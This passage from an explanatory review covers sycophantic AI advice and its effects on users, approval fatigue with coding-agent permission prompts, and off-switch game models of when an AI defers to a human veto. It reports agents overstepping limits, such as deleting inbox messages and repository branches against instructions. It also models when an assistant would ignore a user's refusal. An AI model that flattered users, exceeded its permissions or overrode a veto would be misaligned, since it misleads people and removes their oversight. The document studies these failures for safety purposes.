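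Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The score for willingness to repair the relationship combined their answers on whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

The table uses a regression from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Each coefficient is the estimated difference between the average answers after a sycophantic reply and after a critical reply to the same conflict. The averages are for one of the four conflicts.

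| Answer, from 1 to 7 | After a critical reply | Coefficient | After a sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 3.47 | +2.08 | 5.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 5.15 | −1.34 | 3.81 |
| Quality of the reply | 4.87 | +0.63 | 5.50 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 4.19 | +0.82 | 5.01 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who read the critical reply tended to think they had been wrong, while those who read the sycophantic one tended to think they had been right. The coefficients compare the two groups and do not show how much any one person's opinion changed. People rated the sycophantic reply higher, even though it misled them if the forum's verdict was fair.

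These coefficients apply to replies in a neutral, machine-like tone. Among the half of participants who read replies that sounded like a close friend, sycophancy changed judgement about as much, but it raised rated quality by only 0.22 and willingness to return by 0.26. The difference between the two tones could be due to chance, since it was not significant for either rating after Cheng and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. If it is real, a developer could make criticism more popular by making it friendlier.

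In the second experiment, 801 people read the machine-like replies, and the researchers told half of them that a person had written the advice. That half rated the advice more highly than those who thought it came from an AI. But sycophancy affected both groups' judgement about equally, so being sceptical of AI did not protect people from its flattery.

The messages participants wrote are closer to behaviour than their ratings are. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages they wrote after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

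### Conflicts from people's own lives

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

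Sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were right by 1.03 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49. These effects were roughly half the size of those in the imagined conflicts, or smaller. Sycophancy also raised rated quality by 0.46 and willingness to return by 0.61. Judging by the published margin of error, a random person from the sycophantic group would give a higher quality rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. One user's rating is therefore weak evidence of which version they had, but an A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect the difference.

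Participants do not seem to have noticed the flattery, since they called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford (2026) suggests that one reason is that AI models tend to express approval in an academic tone. For example, when a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model responded that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

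The live experiment is more realistic than the imagined conflicts, but unlike in those conflicts, nobody had independently judged who was at fault. The critical model condemned everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. Those people would have been correct to become more convinced that they were right.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The 2.08 points are therefore the difference between approval and condemnation, and condemnation might account for most of it.

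### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral comparison. They ran five studies with 3,075 people, again using GPT-4o. For the neutral version, a model removed any validating language from each reply before the participant saw it.

In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They felt the sycophantic one gave them more understanding and recognition, but not more useful information. In another study, with 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation, and felt less need to talk about it further.

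The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used an AI system had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of it. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People normally prefer to ask friends and family rather than an AI for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

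Satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The weaker preference for human advice appeared early and persisted, but three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow over years of use.

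The neutral comparison also suggests that a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in their comparison group. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging version, but not detectably more certain than people who used the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Neither study repeated the earlier question about willingness to apologise, so they do not contradict that result.

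### Why most people chose the sycophantic version

A person who rates a single reply has not seen the alternatives. In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the most popular, and 54.6% chose it, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the flattering version were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often mentioned objective advice.

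So ignorance of the alternatives does not fully explain why people preferred the sycophantic version. But they chose after only three exchanges with each version, before they could have acted on any advice. A developer who trained a model on such choices would reward conversations that feel easy, even though the users did not claim that the advice was better.

### More flattery, but no more approval

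*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people do not always rate a model higher when it flatters them more, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. The study compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

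They first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The last two columns show how much higher participants rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
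|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Reference | Reference |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. The ratings also did not reflect the large drop in accuracy between the default and the strongly sycophantic version. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. Users did like the April 2025 GPT-4o update in a much larger A/B test.

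This may be because the default model was already about as agreeable as people wanted. On three sets of test questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. If this explanation is right, a developer who trains on ratings would gain little approval by making the model more flattering, but would still lose approval by making it more objective.

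These results don't show that people preferred false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. The friendlier criticism in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues weakly supports this explanation.

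The versions hardly differed in their effects on people. Participants changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, depending on the version. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, but the evidence for this difference was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on two emails. An AI grader found that the emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions. Compared with the default, the objective version's effect plausibly lay between −0.13 and +0.18 points. The tasks were short and fairly easy, so honest criticism had little chance to help.

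### Agreement in real preference data

The participants in these experiments were not rating answers for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined human comparisons of answers that developers do use for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

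Later studies found a less uniform pattern. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were not detectably more likely to accept the user's framing.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes warranted agreement from sycophancy. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

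| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Chatbot Arena (website users) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreement with valid claims. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

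The difference may depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who have a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. Chatbot Arena users do vote on answers to their own questions, but the comparison does not test the conjecture because the three datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, and answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from two different models.

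RLHF can amplify even a weak preference for agreeable answers. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time (28.4 of 48.2 percentage points). Under the sigmoid formula, this corresponds to a reward 0.36 higher for the more agreeable answer. If a model initially gives the more agreeable answer half the time, training on that reward gap with an optimisation strength of β = 3 would raise the share to about 75%. This would do no harm when the user is right, but the model might also learn to agree when the user is wrong.

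Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the models gave a higher average reward to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect.

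### Is feeling understood a benefit?

The high ratings may accurately reflect a real benefit. Someone upset about a quarrel may want comfort more than a verdict, and feeling understood is good in itself. Participants in the three-week study did feel better after sycophantic conversations than after neutral or challenging ones. But the benefit did not seem to extend beyond the conversations. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the versions, and people in the sycophantic group did not feel better understood by others.

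How much agreement is too much also depends on what people want from an AI system. Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Meng (2026) questioned their method and interpretation in the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, and they conceded in their response that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. These points weaken the claim that the models agree too much, but they do not affect the differences between randomly assigned groups.

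Another objection is that participants reported whether they should apologise, but nobody checked whether they did. The messages are only slightly better evidence, because they were addressed to people in imagined conflicts. The three-week study did ask about behaviour, and people reported spending as much time with others as before. Apologising is also not always right. Being less willing to apologise could be an improvement for a person whose partner treats them badly.

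A conflict also affects someone outside the conversation with the AI. The sister-in-law who cried at Christmas might have gained the most from an apology, but she would never have rated the AI's reply. None of these experiments asked the other person in a real conflict what happened next, so they cannot show whether sycophantic advice harmed that person.

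## Permission prompts in coding agents

A permission prompt appears before a coding agent acts, so a refusal can prevent damage, whereas people rate a chatbot's advice after it has been written. Prompts could therefore be a stronger form of oversight than ratings, but only if people read them and understand what the command would do.

### What a prompt asks

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). A prompt is safer than an instruction to the agent to check first, because the program enforces the pause. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

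Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wants in trying to help, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. One agent at the company misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and in another incident an agent tried to restructure a live database.

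To catch such actions, the user has to judge whether the command is dangerous and whether it belongs to the task. The prompt may not contain enough information for either judgement, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes as new to agents. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if a copy exists, but the command does not show whether one does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

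### Commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. In March, the company had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. It did not explain the rise, which could mean that the agent had improved, users had become less careful, or both.

If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others approves 99.9% of commands. Someone who never reads the prompts and just approves them has an approval rate of 100%, which is almost the same. Real users approve less often than either. If dangerous commands are that rare, nearly all the commands users refuse must be safe ones that they did not want for some other reason.

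Other evidence of fatigue is more direct. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about prompts. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had begun to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". People may well overstate their care in a survey, so any error in these figures probably makes users look more careful than they are.

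Users may consider a plan more carefully than a command, partly because it is in ordinary language and they can compare it with what they asked for. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information to judge by. A plan also comes at the start of a task, while prompts for commands can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started, whereas refusing a command may leave a job half done.

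But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because users often reject a plan to ask for a different version. Users may also adopt the agent's view of what the plan should be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a set of data with a coding agent. At each of four decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't making mistakes, but their approval added little independent judgement.

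### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by planting one in each session of what participants knew only as a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in an artificial workspace and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

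The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the check, and by neither.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
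|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' refusals with the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers rarely noticed the dangers that the check missed, refusing only 5% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

Testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Social pressure like that in the phone experiments is an unlikely cause, because there is no obvious reason for it to grow with the number of prompts. Approval fatigue explains the decline better. But Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who had reached their fiftieth prompt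 may have been mostly those who clicked quickly from the start.

The experiment has other limits:

- Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that the automated check would become the default.
- The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might look more closely, though one who isn't under evaluation might also look less closely.
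- Each tester saw one dangerous command. The test therefore cannot show whether everyone notices about one in seven, or whether one person in seven notices nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could do much better by choosing its reviewers.
- Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check in this test. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Earlier, in March 2026, Anthropic reported that on different data the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

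The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and their tasks may have differed. The comparison also includes only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it is.

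### What one click is worth

These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, the first section's measure of how reliable a reaction is. For dangerous commands, the testers' refusal rate was 13.6% and their approval rate was 86.4%. For safe commands, the best available figure is the 3% refusal rate among real users of Claude Code, since nearly all of their commands are presumably safe. The estimate mixes two populations, because only the users were doing their own work.

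Suppose 1,000 of a million commands are dangerous. People approve 864 of the dangerous commands and 969,030 of the safe ones, so 0.089% of the approved commands are dangerous, compared with 0.10% of all commands. They refuse 136 dangerous commands and 29,970 safe ones, so 0.45% of the refused commands are dangerous. The table shows the same calculation for the start of a session and for the period after 50 prompts.

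| | Whole session | Early | After 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 13.6% | 17% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Risk after an approval | 0.089% | 0.086% | 0.098% |
| Risk after a refusal | 0.45% | 0.56% | 0.17% |

A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence than an approval, but even a refused command is almost certainly safe. A developer can learn almost nothing from an approval given late in a session.

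The conclusion about approvals does not depend much on the mixed populations. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, the ratio for an approval cannot exceed 1/0.864, or 1.16, even if they never refuse a safe one. The figures for refusals are less certain. If the testers refused only 1% of safe commands, the ratio for a tester's refusal would be 13.6 instead of 4.5. The table also assumes that people keep refusing 3% of safe commands throughout a session. If they refuse less of everything as they tire, late refusals could be as informative as early ones, but rarer.

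A company should therefore be careful about having its agent learn from these clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. A single refusal button does not show whether someone objects only to a command or to everything the agent is trying to achieve with it.

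### People who refused more

People noticed far more in Yan's experiment, in which participants who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones and 6% of the necessary ones.

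Here both rates come from the same people. They were 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action as an excessive one (94.1% vs. 40.4%), and 10 times as likely to refuse an excessive action as a necessary one (59.6% vs. 5.9%). Both ratios are about twice those in the estimate for coding agents.

The conditions were easier, though. The day was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had reason to stay alert. They also had no other work to do. Some excessive actions were more objectionable than others. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The study shows that an approval can carry some information when people get few prompts and can understand them, but it does not show that people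 would catch a destructive command.

### Fewer and better questions

One response to fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking about more actions can make the system less safe. Anthropic's figures illustrate how. Suppose a session has 100 commands, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also that the user's chance of refusing it falls from 17% to 5% after the fiftieth prompt. If the agent asks about every command, the user stops the dangerous one 11% of the time. If a filter picks ten commands for the user to review, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, the user stops it 15% of the time (0.9 × 17%), which is slightly better but still lets most dangerous commands through.

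Asking less often may not help if people expect to decide later. In another version of Yan's experiment, 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received fewer prompts, 11 instead of 18 on average, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about and blocked only 40% of excessive actions overall. They felt no less in control than the people who had decided on every action. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, so the comparison cannot show why the rule-setting group approved more.

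The questions put to users could also be better. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether and how the user can undo an action, with a stronger warning if they can't. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check the work at key milestones. Reviewing plans fits this preference and the way developers already work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the task, and continue by verifying its work. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, and some dangers appear only in the details of a command, so individual actions still need checking after a plan is approved.

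### Leaving routine checks to a machine

Automated checks can take over much of that work. On the March figures, and again assuming 1,000 dangerous commands in a million, Claude Code's check would let 170 of the dangerous ones through. A command it allows would have a 0.017% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.089% for one that a person approves. The check would block 830 dangerous commands and about 4,000 safe ones, so only one block in six would be correct. Wrong blocks are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user. These rates also come from two different sets of data, so they are no more exact than the estimate for people.

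An automated warning helps only if the user or the system acts on it. In a third version of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed each action first and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but users approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code's check instead blocks flagged actions by default.

Automated checks also have weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with artificial examples. Anthropic then improved the check and reported that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Yan also cites an independent test in which automated permission systems missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer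 that users had little or no control over.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it said the automated check was no substitute for careful human review in such cases. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if people review more carefully than the testers did. A reviewer who expects a dangerous change, knows the system and has time to work out the effects is much better placed to catch a problem than someone facing a fifty-first prompt. But people can give only a limited number of changes that much attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

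### Automation bias and Article 14

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, for decades in other settings such as aviation. It probably contributed to the results of Jain and colleagues, whose raters became worse at catching an AI fact-checker's mistakes when they saw its verdict. A coding agent that proposes a command likewise presents it as the sensible next step, and people become less vigilant after the agent has worked well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or the company behind it. This can be reasonable, because a reliable agent needs less checking, but it also makes users less alert to rare failures.

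The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it would not normally apply to a coding agent. The provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
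- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These obligations are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

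The requirement to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In the phone experiments, most people complied even after being notified that they could refuse. Awareness may not prevent approval fatigue either, since many practitioners in the survey knew they had become less careful. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. With a coding agent, for example, the provider designs the prompt, but the employer sets the deadline. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything."

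Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If two reviewers each independently noticed 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would notice 25%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both would see the same uninformative prompt and each might assume that the other was reading it.

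The article also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. An organisation could measure this as the testers' employer did, by occasionally showing its reviewers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and counting how many refuse it.

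## A human veto in the off-switch game

A coding agent waits at a permission prompt because the program around it enforces the pause. A more capable system might be able to skip the pause, so theorists have asked whether it would have any reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that it would if the person's answer gave it information it lacked.

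### Why a system would wait

The game has two players, a person and an AI system whose only aim is to do what is best for that person. The system is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. The person knows whether U is positive or negative but cannot give the system a formula for it in advance. The system has only a probability for each possible value of U, and it moves first.

| System's choice | Person's choice | Value to the person |
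|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | None | U |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Switch the system off | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. As far as the assistant knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the outcome is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

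In general, waiting is better than the best alternative by

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

Here P is a probability and E is an average. The first term is what the person would lose if the system switched itself off, and the second is the expected harm from acting without asking. In the hotel example, the terms are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

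Waiting helps only because whether Alice refuses depends on U. If the system were switched off at random, waiting would never be better than choosing the best option immediately.

### How a few mistakes change the result

The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. Neth considers an assistant that is already fairly confident, with the booking's value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Asking is then worth

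0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the assistant then does better by booking without asking. In the earlier example, where it was less sure, it would keep asking until the error rate reached about 31%. The assistant decides based on the error rate it expects, so overestimating how often users make mistakes has the same effect as real mistakes.

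A refusal can be strong evidence and still not change the assistant's decision. If ε is 2%, Alice is 49 times as likely to say no when she would dislike the hotel as when she would like it. Her no raises the chance that she would dislike it from 10% to 84%. But a stay she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and an assistant free to ignore her answer would book the hotel anyway.

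Neth sees this as a serious problem for the whole approach. Because the system is uncertain about what people want, developers weren't supposed to have to specify it exactly. But if people make mistakes, whether the system defers to them depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and these are presumably just as hard to get right.

The confident assistant gains only 0.5 by asking, so it should not ask if interrupting Alice reduces her utility by more than that. In the earlier estimates for coding agents, people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, asking about every command is worthwhile only if a dangerous one does at least 220 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

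Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that human error weakens their result, giving the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warned that a system that is overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a system that learns from the choices of an imperfect person. They also found that the system has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty is therefore a fragile safeguard, because that reason weakens as the system becomes surer, whether or not it is right.

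### Deleting files when each side knows half

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks. The person is still perfectly rational, and both sides still want the same result.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

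| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for the user's answer. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user answers as before, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from users with version 1.0, who would have refused legacy code that works on their computers.

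The user's answer depends only on the version number. If the assistant asks about all code, the user is equally likely to refuse code that works and code that doesn't, so a refusal gives no evidence about compatibility (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the assistant asks only about modern code, the same user, with the same knowledge and rule for answering, refuses exactly when the code would crash the computer.

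The results are simpler if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if neither knows everything about the situation. If that side is the person, the system can always wait for their answer without loss. The system never needs to wait if it is the better-informed side, because the person's answer cannot tell it anything new.

Garber and colleagues show that a system may wait less often as the person learns more. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

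| User's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If users can see only the first digit of their version number, the assistant does best by always asking permission, which gives an average payoff of 1. If users could see the full number and the assistant still always asked, users with 1.0 would refuse and users with 1.1 would approve, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. The assistant therefore does best by asking only about type B and running type A without permission, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

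Better communication can also make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. They do not establish how often such cases arise in practice. Within the model, less waiting is not a loss, because extra information or communication never lowers the average result when both sides play as well as possible.

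### Obeying someone who knows less

It would still be a mistake to build real systems that act without permission whenever they seem to know better. The case for doing so depends on the system and the person wanting the same thing. An assistant with mistaken goals could justify ignoring a refusal the same way an assistant with the right goals could, by pointing out that the user lacks some information. A developer who cannot verify a system's goals cannot tell which kind of assistant it is. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff is not always desirable.

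In the file-deletion game, always waiting loses 0.75 per task if the assistant's goals are right. Suppose that 1 assistant in 100 has the wrong goals, and that a veto would prevent an average of D in harm per task from such an assistant. Waiting is then better overall if 0.01 × D is more than 0.99 × 0.75, which means D is above about 74, or roughly 15 times the harm of the crash in the example. Losing years of work could easily be that much worse than a crash. Users can usually reverse a mistaken refusal of useful code, but they may not be able to recover deleted files.

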